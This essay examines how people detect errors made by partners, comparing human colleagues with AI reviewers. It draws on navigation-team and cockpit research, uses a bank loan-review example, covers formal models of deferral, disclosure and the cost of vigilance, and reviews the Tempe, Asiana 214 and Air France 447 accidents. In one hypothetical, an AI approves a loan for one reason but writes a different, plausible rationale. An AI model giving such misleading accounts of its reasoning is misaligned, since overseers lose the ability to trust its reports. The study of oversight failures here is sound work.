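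Near a port, a ship's navigation team repeatedly works out the ship's position. Observers sight landmarks through telescopic sights and report each bearing as a three-digit number. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on a chart. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the team always uses three, which cross to form a small triangle. If one bearing is wrong, the triangle grows, so the plotter can tell that somebody has made a mistake without having watched anyone.

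Hutchins used the term *horizon of observation* for the part of the team's work that a member can see or hear. The more of the work members can observe, the more chances they have to catch a slip. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 book chapter by Hutchins, adds that the team's tools and conversations are *open*, so other members can follow what someone is doing and step in. A chart on a table is open in this sense, unlike a sum done in someone's head.

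The members also have *overlapping knowledge*. Novices start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting them, which is the same order the information follows. A plotter who receives a bad bearing has therefore usually taken bearings and knows how they can go wrong.

In one example, a ship lay directly west of a harbour at noon, and a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. He marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance, far to the west of the ship, but left out the time needed to get there. A more experienced sailor saw the mark and told him that a ship due back by four would not sail on to that point. The sailor could see the mistake because the work was on the chart, and could correct it because he understood how the novice had been thinking.

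### Four conditions for detecting an error

Seifert and Hutchins named four things that a person needs in order to detect another's error. A longer version of the paper by Seifert and Hutchins words them most fully:

- *Access*: the detector "must have access to the errorful behavior or some indication of it". On the ship, a large triangle is such an indication.
- *Knowledge or expectation*: the detector needs "knowledge of the process being performed or some expectation about its correct outcome".
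- *Attention*: the detector "must attend to the errorful behavior and monitor it in terms of expectation". A heavy workload does double damage, because people make more errors and have less attention to spare for those of others.
- *Perspective*: "Different perspectives can result in focus of attention on different aspects of the task". An observer may treat a bearing as three digits to read out, while the plotter has to treat it as a direction and is therefore more likely to notice an impossible one.

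These conditions come from close observation of a few ships rather than from an experiment, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. Seifert and Hutchins suggested that a display of the full compass circle would help observers notice implausible bearings, but they warned that an observer who knows what to expect may read the instrument differently.

Some of the ships had an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who did none of the calculations and only watched for errors. This was probably the role on board most like an overseer's. The evaluator could concentrate on whether the results matched the world outside, but often caught an error later than someone involved in the process could have. Having an evaluator also left the team with one fewer skilled person to do the work.

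### Information that people give off by acting

Colleagues learn a good deal about each other by watching rather than talking. Segal used the term *consequential communication* for information that a person gives off merely by doing a job and that an observer picks up. A passenger who sees a driver glance repeatedly at the street signs may guess that the driver is lost. If the driver looks down to tune the radio, the passenger knows that the driver isn't watching the road.

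Segal imagined an aircraft that a pilot could control by thought alone. Even if the technology worked perfectly, the copilot would see no hand reach for a lever and would learn of a mistaken command only when the aircraft responded. Hutchins, in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, gives a real example of a lost cue. In the old Boeing 727, when a pilot adjusted the trim, which balances the aircraft in flight, a wheel spun noisily, so the other pilot knew about the adjustment without looking. Hutchins noted that designers had removed many such sounds from cockpits while adding more and more alarms.

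Silence can also be informative. If the pilot who handles the radio does not answer an instruction from air traffic control, the other pilot notices because both know an answer is due. A loan officer can learn little from the lack of a flag from an AI reviewer unless she knows just as clearly when the AI should report.

Segal analysed videos from a NASA simulator study to find out whether pilots use consequential communication. Other researchers had designed the study to compare checklists. In it, 24 airline pilots flew in crews of two. Four crews used a paper checklist, four used an electronic one on a touchscreen and had to touch every item, and four used an automatic version that checked about 70% of the items itself. Shortly after take-off, a simulated bird strike damaged both engines, and each crew had to return and land.

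One pilot flew while the other worked through the checklist. Segal's team recorded how long each pilot looked across at the other's screen and what the other was doing at the time. In nine of the 12 crews, pilots looked across more often than expected by chance after their partner touched the screen. The table gives the share of the flying pilot's looking time that occurred while the partner was operating the screen. It also gives the number of crews that shut down an engine, a response that another researcher, Kathleen Mosier, had counted as wrong.

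| Checklist | Looking time that coincided with the partner's actions | Crews that shut down an engine |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 12.5% | 1 of 4 |
| Electronic, every item by hand | 60% | 2 of 4 |
| Electronic, mostly automatic | 72% | 3 of 4 |

The design of a checklist changed how pilots watched each other, although looks across the cockpit took up only 2.4% of the flight on average. The rate of speech did not differ between the groups, so a study of the crews' conversation alone would have missed the change. Part of the difference is unsurprising, because a pilot with a paper list had less reason to touch the screen. The cameras also could not catch glances made without a turn of the head.

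It is unclear whether the extra watching helped. An observer in the cockpit gave the crews with the automatic checklist the highest overall ratings, which conflicts with Mosier's count. Segal also questioned that count because returning quickly to the runway may have mattered more, and five of the six fastest crews had electronic checklists. He concluded that the results could not support a strong causal link between consequential communication and performance. The results show that people look when a partner acts visibly, but the partner in every crew was human.

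### A language model as the partner

None of these researchers was writing about language models, the AI systems that read and write text, so what follows extends their ideas to those systems. The table compares the cues a loan officer might get from a colleague at the next desk with what she gets when a language model reviews the same files.

| Cue from a colleague | What it may tell the officer | What she gets from a language model |
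|---|---|---|
| Hesitating before an answer | The case was difficult | A delay that also depends on the length of the text and the load on the computers |
| A doubtful tone | The colleague is unsure | Fluent prose, whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Opening a document, pointing at a figure | Which evidence the colleague has used | Nothing, unless the software displays it |
| Spending two minutes or an hour on a file | How thorough the check was | An answer within seconds or minutes, for a long file or a short one |
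| Grumbling that the scans are getting worse | A problem is building up across many files | Nothing, unless the system keeps track across files and reports the trend |
| Looking tired or rushed | This afternoon's work needs a second look | No outward sign of a bad run |

The loss of these cues affects *access* first. The officer sees the verdict and perhaps a written rationale, but a language model generates both as text, and the rationale may not show how the verdict arose. Suppose the AI approves an offer mainly because the bank has lent to the applicant before, but writes that the stated income matches the payslips. The officer checks the payslips, finds that they match, and is satisfied. People also give reasons that were not their real ones, but an officer who saw that a colleague never opened the payslips has independent evidence that something is wrong when the colleague cites them.

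*Knowledge* is harder to acquire as well. The plotter had once taken bearings, but the loan officer has no comparable experience of a language model's work. When a colleague handles a complicated contract correctly, the officer can reasonably assume that the simple addition at the end is right too. A language model may interpret the contract well and then get the sum wrong, or cite a document that is not in the file. An officer who checks the parts that people find difficult will therefore look in the wrong place. However, some of these errors are so strange that she may spot them more easily than an ordinary slip.

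An AI's speed and uniform fluency make it harder for an officer to decide where to direct her attention. If the AI reviews 200 files in a morning, she has to choose which to read, and 200 equally polished summaries give her no reason to pick one over another. A human colleague's sigh or long pause would have drawn her to the difficult file without extra effort.

*Perspective* is the one condition on which an AI partner may have an advantage. The AI can compare thousands of offers, while the officer can phone the applicant. The benefit disappears if she reads the AI's summary first and then looks at the file only to check the summary. Hutchins points out that people detect errors by comparing representations of the same thing that come from different sources or processes. The officer would therefore do better to calculate the monthly repayment herself than to reread the AI's explanation of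 it.

### When a human's failure goes unseen

The strongest evidence against a simple contrast between humans and machines comes from Norman's own paper. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. The first officer had said that the approach was too low, and the captain had not replied. The first officer did not notice that the captain was incapacitated, and possibly already dead from a heart attack. The captain hardly ever replied, although the rules required it, and he often flew low. He was also the president of the airline and had only just hired the first officer.

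Investigators of the Cape Cod crash cited an earlier United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. The aircraft hit the ground in 25% of cases. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were noticeably reluctant to take control. The two pilots sat side by side and had trained for the same job, so access and overlapping knowledge were about as good as they could be. On Cape Cod, at least, expectation failed, because silence was normal for that captain and did not reveal that anything was wrong.

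Norman used the crash to argue that the real problem is missing feedback, whether the partner is a person or a machine. If he is right, the popular claim is too broad, because an AI's errors are harder to notice only when it gives less feedback than the colleague it replaces. Many colleagues give very little. Two radiologists who read the same scans on different days, for example, don't see each other hesitate. The second readers in the Strasbourg simulation saw only boxes on an image, whether a radiologist or an AI had drawn them, so replacing the radiologist with an AI removed few cues.

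An organisation can also get information from an AI that it could hardly get from a colleague. It can log every document the software opened. It can also run the same file again with one fact changed, such as by removing the applicant's earlier loans, and see whether the verdict changes. The software can start afresh each time, whereas a colleague would remember the file. A bank can also require the AI to report which pages of each file it could not read. Norman thought that commenting sensibly on an unforeseen anomaly would take more intelligence than the automation of his day had. A language model can write such comments, but someone would have to test whether they are accurate and whether they come so often that the officer stops reading them.

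These tools make information easier to get, but they don't ensure that anyone looks at it. The control wheel was also there for anyone to see. A log helps only if someone opens it, and a rerun with a changed fact helps only if someone already suspects which fact to change.

A procedure can also direct attention. Hutchins describes one that a major airline introduced in the late 1980s to stop aircraft from flying at the wrong altitude. The pilot who sets a new altitude announces it and points at the display until the other pilot has read the number aloud. Hutchins counts eight opportunities to detect an error in this procedure, compared with four in the standard one. A bank could similarly have the officer read the loan amount from the original contract, rather than from the AI's summary, before she releases an offer.

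### What the theory predicts

If missing cues are what hide an AI's errors, several things should follow:

- People who see only a finished verdict should miss the same error about equally often, whether a colleague or an AI made it. A colleague's errors should become easier to notice when the two can watch each other or talk.
- Faults that build up slowly while a partner compensates for them should go unnoticed for longer than sudden ones.
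- A sign of doubt should help people to reject wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones, but only if the partner really is wrong more often when it appears. Fluent explanations that sound the same for right and wrong answers should not help.
- Information that appears where people are already looking should help more than the same information in a log.
- People should catch more errors in work that they have done themselves.

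Experimenters can test the first of these predictions in two ways. They can show everyone the same wrong answer and tell half the participants that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from a person. This keeps the cues the same, so any difference between the groups must come from what people believe about AIs, such as that computers do not make arithmetic mistakes. To test the effect of the cues themselves, experimenters would have to let some participants watch or question a real colleague at work, then compare how often people catch the colleague's errors with how often they catch the same errors from an AI.

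## Formal models of who decides and what the other is told

Missing cues may explain why a partner's errors go unnoticed, but an organisation also has to decide which cases a person should review and how much to tell her about the AI's opinion. Formal models provide a way to calculate answers to these questions. Each model depends on an assumption about how hard the person will work, and most of the disagreement between models comes from differences in that assumption.

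Suppose a bank's software writes 10,000 loan offers, of which 100 are bad, and an AI reviewer checks them all. The AI flags 90 of the bad offers and 5% of the good ones.

| | AI flags | AI passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad offers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good offers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |
| Share that is bad | 15% | 0.1% (about 1 in 940) | 1% |

### Where the human should look

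A loan officer who can read only some of the offers will probably start with the flagged ones, where one in every six or seven is bad. By reading these, she can release good offers that the AI stopped, but she can't find any of the ten bad offers that it passed.

She may even let through bad offers that the AI flagged. Suppose she has the final say on all 585 flagged offers, recognises 80% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 10% of the good ones. The bank then sends out about 445 good offers that the AI would have blocked, but also 18 bad ones, which raises the number of bad offers that reach customers from 10 to 28.

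The bad offers that the AI misses are all among the offers it passed, and finding them takes many checks. On average, only 1 in 1,000 passed offers is bad, so a random sample of 500 will more often than not contain none. A bank that finds nothing wrong in such a sample has learned little about how often its AI misses bad offers.

The search is easier if the AI gives each offer a score instead of only a flag, because the officer can begin with the offers it came closest to flagging. Some breast-screening programmes sort mammograms by AI score for a similar reason. Scores do not help her find a bad offer that the AI rated perfectly safe, because that offer will be among the last she reads.

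### Why a second check adds less than it seems

Now suppose that the bank pays the officer to reread all 9,415 passed offers. She recognises 80% of bad offers in her ordinary work, so the bank expects her to find eight of the ten. The correct calculation is:

*chance that both miss = the AI's miss rate × the human's miss rate on the cases the AI missed*

If her errors are independent of the AI's, she catches 80% of its misses, and two of the 100 bad offers get through. If she catches only 30% of them, seven get through (10% × 70% = 7%). She then stops three bad offers instead of eight, even though her record on ordinary files is as good as before.

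Her catch rate can fall for two reasons. One is *shared blind spots*. The offers that the AI misses may be hard for anybody to catch, such as one that rests on a flawless forged payslip, and the officer would miss them even without the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports some overlap of this kind between volunteers and a language model that judged the same statements. The volunteers did not see the model's assessments, but their own were still correlated with them, by 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. These correlations are weak, so the volunteers had plenty to add. A second AI might add less, since *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the errors of AI agents may be more correlated than those of humans.

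The other reason is *reduced attention*, as the officer grows complacent after the AI has been right on hundreds of files. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this as a choice. People have less reason to make an effort when the AI is better, so a better AI can produce a worse joint result. Dell'Acqua tested the model by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Agarwal and colleagues report that, in his experiment, more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with the less precise AI.

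A bank can find out whether its officers need to be more attentive or need more evidence by giving them offers that the AI is known to have missed, without mentioning the AI. If the officers catch 80%, the bank should work on their attention. If they catch 30%, more attention will help little, and they need evidence that the AI didn't have, such as from a phone call to the employer.

When either partner can change the other's result, their order matters too. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Zhong in which each member of a chain may correct an error or introduce a new one. The member with the highest ratio of correction rate to new-error rate should decide last. Suppose that 10% of draft decisions are wrong, that the AI corrects 60% of the wrong ones and makes 5% of the right ones wrong, and that the officer corrects 50% and makes 2% wrong. Her ratio is 25 and the AI's is 12.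 If she goes last, 6.1% of the final decisions are wrong, compared with 7.4% if the AI does, even though the AI corrects a larger share of the wrong decisions it sees. The calculation assumes that she works equally hard in either position, and her ratio falls if she checks less carefully because the AI has already reviewed the file.

### The deferral rule

Most organisations can't afford two checks on every case, so they need a rule for who judges what. They can set this rule by comparing expected losses, multiplying the cost of each possible mistake by its probability. Say a missed bad offer costs the bank $1,000, a false alarm $100, and having the officer read a file $20.

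If the AI decides alone, it can pass the offer and risk a miss, or stop it and risk a false alarm, and it chooses the option with the lower expected loss. If the officer decides, the bank bears the expected loss from her misses and false alarms, plus the $20 cost of asking her. The human should therefore judge a case when the AI's expected loss is greater than the human's expected loss plus the cost of asking.

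The table applies this rule to a typical flagged offer and a typical passed one, again with an officer who misses 20% of bad offers and wrongly stops 10% of good ones.

| | Flagged offer (15% likely to be bad) | Passed offer (0.1% likely to be bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the AI passes it | $150 | $1 |
| Expected loss if the AI stops it | $85 | $99.90 |
| AI's expected loss (the cheaper option) | $85 | $1 |
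| Officer's expected loss | $30 + $8.50 = $38.50 | $0.20 + $10 = $10.20 |
| Officer's expected loss plus the cost of asking | $58.50 | $30.20 |
| Who should judge | The officer | The AI |

The AI should keep the passed offer even if the officer's time were free. If she reread the whole pile, she would catch at most eight bad offers and wrongly stop about 940 good ones. But if a missed bad offer cost more than about $35,000, it would be worth having her read every file.

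This rule treats the officer's error rates as fixed, regardless of how many files she has read that day or what she believes about the AI.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

A real bank does not know its officer's error rates for each kind of offer. Methods for *learning to defer* estimate from past decisions which cases the human handles better than the model. They improve on rejection learning, an older approach in which a model hands over any case it is too unsure about and incurs a fixed penalty each time. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) showed that a fixed penalty is right only if the human is equally good at every case.

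They gave the example of a program that detects skin cancer and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its uncertainty. The same can happen at the bank. If the officer misses 60% of bad offers to seasonal workers and wrongly stops 30% of the good ones, her expected loss on a flagged offer of this kind is $115.50 before the cost of asking. The AI's expected loss is $85, so the AI should make the decision.

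The method of Madras and colleagues works as follows:

1. Collect past cases for which both the right answer and the human's decision are known.
2. Have the model produce two outputs for each case: a prediction, and a probability of handing the case over.
3. Add up the loss of the whole system. This is the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the human's loss on those it hands over, with an optional charge for each handover.
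4. Adjust both outputs to reduce that total, and repeat.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a stronger mathematical basis. They treated handing over as one more answer the program can give, next to "good" and "bad", and counted it as an error whenever the expert was wrong. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a more general version that adds a fixed charge for consulting the expert, like the $20 at the bank. Programs can't easily minimise a raw count of errors, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smoother measure. They proved that this measure is *consistent*, which roughly means that minimising it leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

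Madras and colleagues tested their method on criminal records and health-insurance data, using other programs with some extra information in place of human decision-makers. In one test, the researchers made the simulated human unreliable for one group, such as younger defendants, by reversing 30% of its decisions in that group. This left it less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations still beat either one alone, because they handed the simulated human more cases from the group it judged well.

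These results show that the method can find a fixed pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Madras and colleagues describe the human as a "fixed, unknown black-box", so in their model neither her effort nor her accuracy responds to the rule. Two things can go wrong when a bank relies on such a rule.

The AI's confidence may be *miscalibrated*. An AI is calibrated if about 15% of the offers it rates 15% likely to be bad really are bad. Suppose it rates offers with forged payslips at 0.1% when 5% of them are bad. Its expected loss is then calculated as $1, against $30.20 for the officer, so under the deferral rule the AI decides these offers itself. At the true rate, the AI's expected loss is $50 and the officer's is $39.50, including the cost of asking, so she should have judged them. Since she never sees these files, she can't report the problem. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer with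 past assessments and the true outcomes can recalibrate an AI, and repeat this as the cases slowly change. But a bank may take years to learn that a loan was bad, and a new kind of forgery can spread much faster.

The human's accuracy may also change with the mix of cases. The officer's 20% miss rate was measured when she read every kind of offer. Under the rule, she reads only flagged offers, which may be harder. If she now misses 40% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 25% of the good ones, her expected loss is about $101, including the cost of asking. That is more than the AI's $85, so the rule sends her files that should stay with the AI. The bank has to measure her accuracy again after it introduces the rule.

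### Choosing what to tell the human

The deferral rule determines who decides, but not what the human should know about the AI's assessment. Agarwal and fellow economists built a model that determines both. In it, the AI either advises a person or decides alone.

In the model, an AI gives a calibrated probability, x, that a statement is true, and V(x) is the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see that probability. An AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. For example, if it rates a statement 80% likely to be true, it answers "true" and is right 80% of the time. The designer should automate the cases where the AI's accuracy is higher than V(x) and give the rest to people.

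How much to disclose depends on the shape of V. In the first stage of the experiment, the estimated curve was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends. By this estimate, people who see a figure of 24% classify 73% of statements correctly, those who see 57% classify 64% correctly, and those who see 81% classify 79% correctly. If designers replaced all three figures with the overall average of 65%, accuracy would fall from about 73% to 67%. When V curves upwards like this (is convex), making the AI's assessment less precise never helps, so people should see the exact figure. But if precise figures discouraged effort strongly enough, V could curve downwards in places, and a vaguer message would then work better.

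In this model, automation improves accuracy only because people use the AI's advice badly. Someone who correctly combined the AI's figure with her own knowledge would never do worse than the AI alone, so excluding her would only save time.

The model allows people's effort to vary, but only with the figure they see. An officer who sees "15%" must be equally accurate whether the AI sends her 50 files or 5,000, which rules out fatigue. The model can also fail when the human and the AI share all their information, because the same figure can lead to different accuracy. Suppose an officer sees "50%" for a group of offers. If the AI was unsure about each one, she can only guess too. If the designers had instead mixed clearly good offers with clearly bad ones and shown her the average, she would judge every one correctly.

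### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the model online in 2024. American adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. They could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o, then a leading language model, and it had no internet access.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's assessment. The researchers used the results to estimate V and work out the best arrangements. They then tested five arrangements on new participants, who each judged eight statements per arrangement. For arrangements with automation, the accuracy in the table includes the statements the AI decided alone.

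| Cases the AI decides alone | What people see about the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Those it rates below 33% or above 69% | The exact assessment | 74.9% |
| Those it rates below about 40% or above about 67% | Only the average for the remaining cases | 74.7% |
| None | One of three figures, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| None | The exact assessment | 72.3% |
| None | Only the share of all statements that are true | 68.9% |

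The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The best arrangement improved on this by 1.6 percentage points. It let the AI decide when it was confident, and gave people the uncertain cases together with the AI's exact assessment. Hiding the assessment on the uncertain cases made no significant difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from choosing well which cases to give to people. When people had to decide every case, the AI's advice mattered much more, and three coarse figures worked about as well as exact ones.

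The first-stage estimates predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements to within 1.6 points. A standard sorting method would have done worse, because it assumes that people stay as accurate on a group of cases as they were without advice. For the statements in the lowest traffic-light group, that assumption gives an accuracy of 61%, but people who saw the group's figure reached 73%. The model's largest error was to underestimate the accuracy of people who received no advice. Agarwal and colleagues think the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people, which is a mild form of shared blind spots.

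Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain. Spending less time made their own judgment only slightly worse. Overconfidence was a bigger problem, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting people's excessive trust in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's advice would raise it by only 0.1. In an earlier study, by contrast, radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight but did not overrate their own judgment. Amateurs and professionals may therefore ignore an AI for different reasons.

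The researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, with web access. They recruited no new participants and assumed that V stays the same. Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time, and the best arrangement would reach 86.7% by sending 13.9% of the statements to people. If people decided every case with Sol's advice, accuracy would be 83.0%. Requiring a human decision would therefore lower accuracy by 3.4 percentage points compared with leaving everything to the AI, up from one point in the original experiment.

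To apply this result, a bank would have to give misses more weight, which the model allows, and estimate V for its own officers. The experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally, and by that measure a bank that sent out all 10,000 offers unchecked would be 99% accurate.

### Why vigilance costs more as errors grow rarer

The models above treat human effort as either fixed or a response to the AI's assessment. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School instead treat it as something an employer has to pay for. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which it costs more to motivate people to check an AI properly as the AI becomes more reliable.

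A payment scheme shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose the bank pays the officer a bonus for every passed offer on which the final decision turns out to be right. Reading a file carefully takes effort that she values at $2. Her care changes the outcome only if the AI was wrong, which happens in 10 of 9,415 files, and she notices, which she does 80% of the time. Care therefore raises her chance of a bonus by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the bonus must be about $2,350 to justify the effort. She would earn it on almost every file, including the thousands that were fine anyway, so the bank would pay about $22 million to stop eight bad offers. If the AI improved and missed only five, the bonus would have to double.

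Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the AI errs with probability *p* and a person who makes effort *e* catches a share *q(e)* of its errors, the final result is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q(e)*). When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More complicated bonus schemes may slow this growth, but if they reward only the accuracy of the final result, the pay needed still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

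The proof does not cover a reward that the bank pays only when the officer overturns a wrong pass. This would in theory cost far less, about $19,000 for some eight rewards of $2,350 each. But the officer would have to read nearly 1,200 files for each reward, and the bank would have to establish the truth about every offer she overturned.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If the bank puts a known bad offer, marked as passed, into 2% of the files, a bonus of $125 for each one the officer catches is enough. If she catches about 150 of roughly 190 planted offers, the bonuses also cost roughly $19,000, however rare the AI's own errors are. She must not be able to tell which files are planted, so Yin and colleagues suggest mixing altered AI outputs with mistakes the AI made in the past. Past mistakes can also reveal shared blind spots that somebody eventually discovered, while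 an obvious planted error shows only whether she is paying attention.

These models assume that a worker is rational, prefers to avoid effort and responds only to pay, and that her employer cannot see how much effort she makes. Yin and colleagues tested their model on simulated workers of this kind, so the results are not evidence about real people. Many officers also care about doing their job well, which would lower the bonus they need. But a worker may misjudge the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how these mistakes affect people's effort, and thus whether a better AI leads to better joint results. An officer who thinks the AI misses one offer in 9,000, when it actually misses ten in 9,000, will see little point in working for a bonus that would be large enough if she knew the true rate.

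According to Wharton's summary, a company might rationally respond to the paradox by delaying a better AI, doing without human checks and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. A more attractive option is an AI whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose all ten misses are among 200 offers to seasonal workers. One in 20 of these offers is bad, so the bonus for each correct decision falls to $50, and the total to $10,000. This approach works only while the misses stay in that group, so somebody still has to sample the other 9,215 files.

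## What accident and incident reports show

The formal models treat attention as something an employer can buy. Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct where a person's attention went, what the machine was doing and how many seconds were left. In each of the four accidents below, a machine drove or flew while people oversaw it, so the accidents mainly show how a human check on a machine fails. In three of them, though, a second person or system could also have caught the problem.

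### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was an operator whose job was to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

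| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched several times between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified it as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
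| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle directly ahead, and began a one-second pause without braking or sounding an alert | Looking down until about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged because the operator took the wheel | Steering left |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was walking into the car's lane. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was the main safeguard during the pause, but she received no signal that it had begun. Her tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, so even if she had been looking at it, she would not have learned that the software had spent about four seconds failing to settle on a classification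 for the object ahead.

The operator was not watching the road because her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, which the NTSB called a typical effect of automation complacency. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to a request, but the alert before the crash left her only 0.2 seconds. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would still have been too late to stop the car, which needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking. To prevent the crash, the system would have had to warn her while its classification of the object was still changing. Warning her at every unstable classification would presumably have caused many false alarms, which Uber had tried to avoid.

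Uber had also removed two other forms of oversight. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which would have checked the same road independently and could have stopped the car. Uber switched off Volvo's system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy, the standard car also stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system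 on.

The NTSB spread the blame more widely than one might expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. It criticised Uber for rarely reviewing video from the cameras it had installed to watch its operators, and for having no adequate plan against complacency.

More alerts do not always help. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla driver who died in 2016 when his car drove under a lorry crossing the highway. The car's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision, had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds in total, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. Unlike in Tempe, where the alert came too late, this driver had many warnings and had apparently learned to disregard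 them.

### An unnoticed mode on Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The captain at the controls was still learning to fly the 777. The captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot was observing.

The machine at issue was the autothrottle, which adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains how the trainee switched off this speed control without meaning to:

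1. The aircraft was too high, so he selected an autopilot mode that he expected would bring it down faster.
2. This mode flies the aircraft towards whatever altitude the crew has selected. The selected altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed.

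The trainee had set that higher altitude less than a minute earlier, in case the crew had to abandon the landing. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a talk by two of the accident's investigators, who said that a display had shown the change of mode for ten seconds. None of the three pilots noticed it. Asiana's procedures required the trainee to call out the mode he selected, but he did not, and the instructor was busy with the wing flaps at the time. The instructor therefore missed both the trainee's mistake and the machine's change of mode, although he was sitting next to the trainee and supervising him.

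The crew believed that the autothrottle was still holding the speed. The trainee also believed that it would add thrust by itself if the aircraft became too slow. It often does, but the trade publisher Informa Markets points out that it does not when it is connected and in HOLD, even though it does when fully disconnected. Boeing's manuals did not explain this exception properly. One of Asiana's instructors had noticed it and said he had warned a class that included the trainee. If so, that one warning did not correct the trainee's belief.

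Because the pilots thought the machine was controlling the speed, they turned to other tasks. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the trainee took at least 24. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers intended it for cruising at altitude, where pilots have more time and height to recover.

At about 200 feet, the crew knew that the aircraft was too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until it was below 100 feet and could no longer do so. Rosenkrans reports that each captain thought the other was responsible for starting the climb. An organisation that lets either of two partners stop a decision runs the same risk unless its rules direct each of them to act at once, without waiting for the other.

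### A sudden handover on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had been flying the aircraft while the captain rested and two copilots sat at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft's computers responded as designed by rejecting the unreliable speed readings, disconnecting the autopilot and autothrottle, and switching to control rules with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

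So the copilots received control without preparation, just as they lost their speed readings and some of the aircraft's usual protections. The pilot at the controls raised the nose steeply while trying to level the wings. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept pulling back on the stick.

According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain returned after about 90 seconds, and the aircraft remained stalled until it hit the sea. The sequence took less than four and a half minutes. The crew never diagnosed the stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. No pilot mentioned the warning. The cockpit also did not directly display the angle at which the air met the wings, which would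 have shown the stall most clearly.

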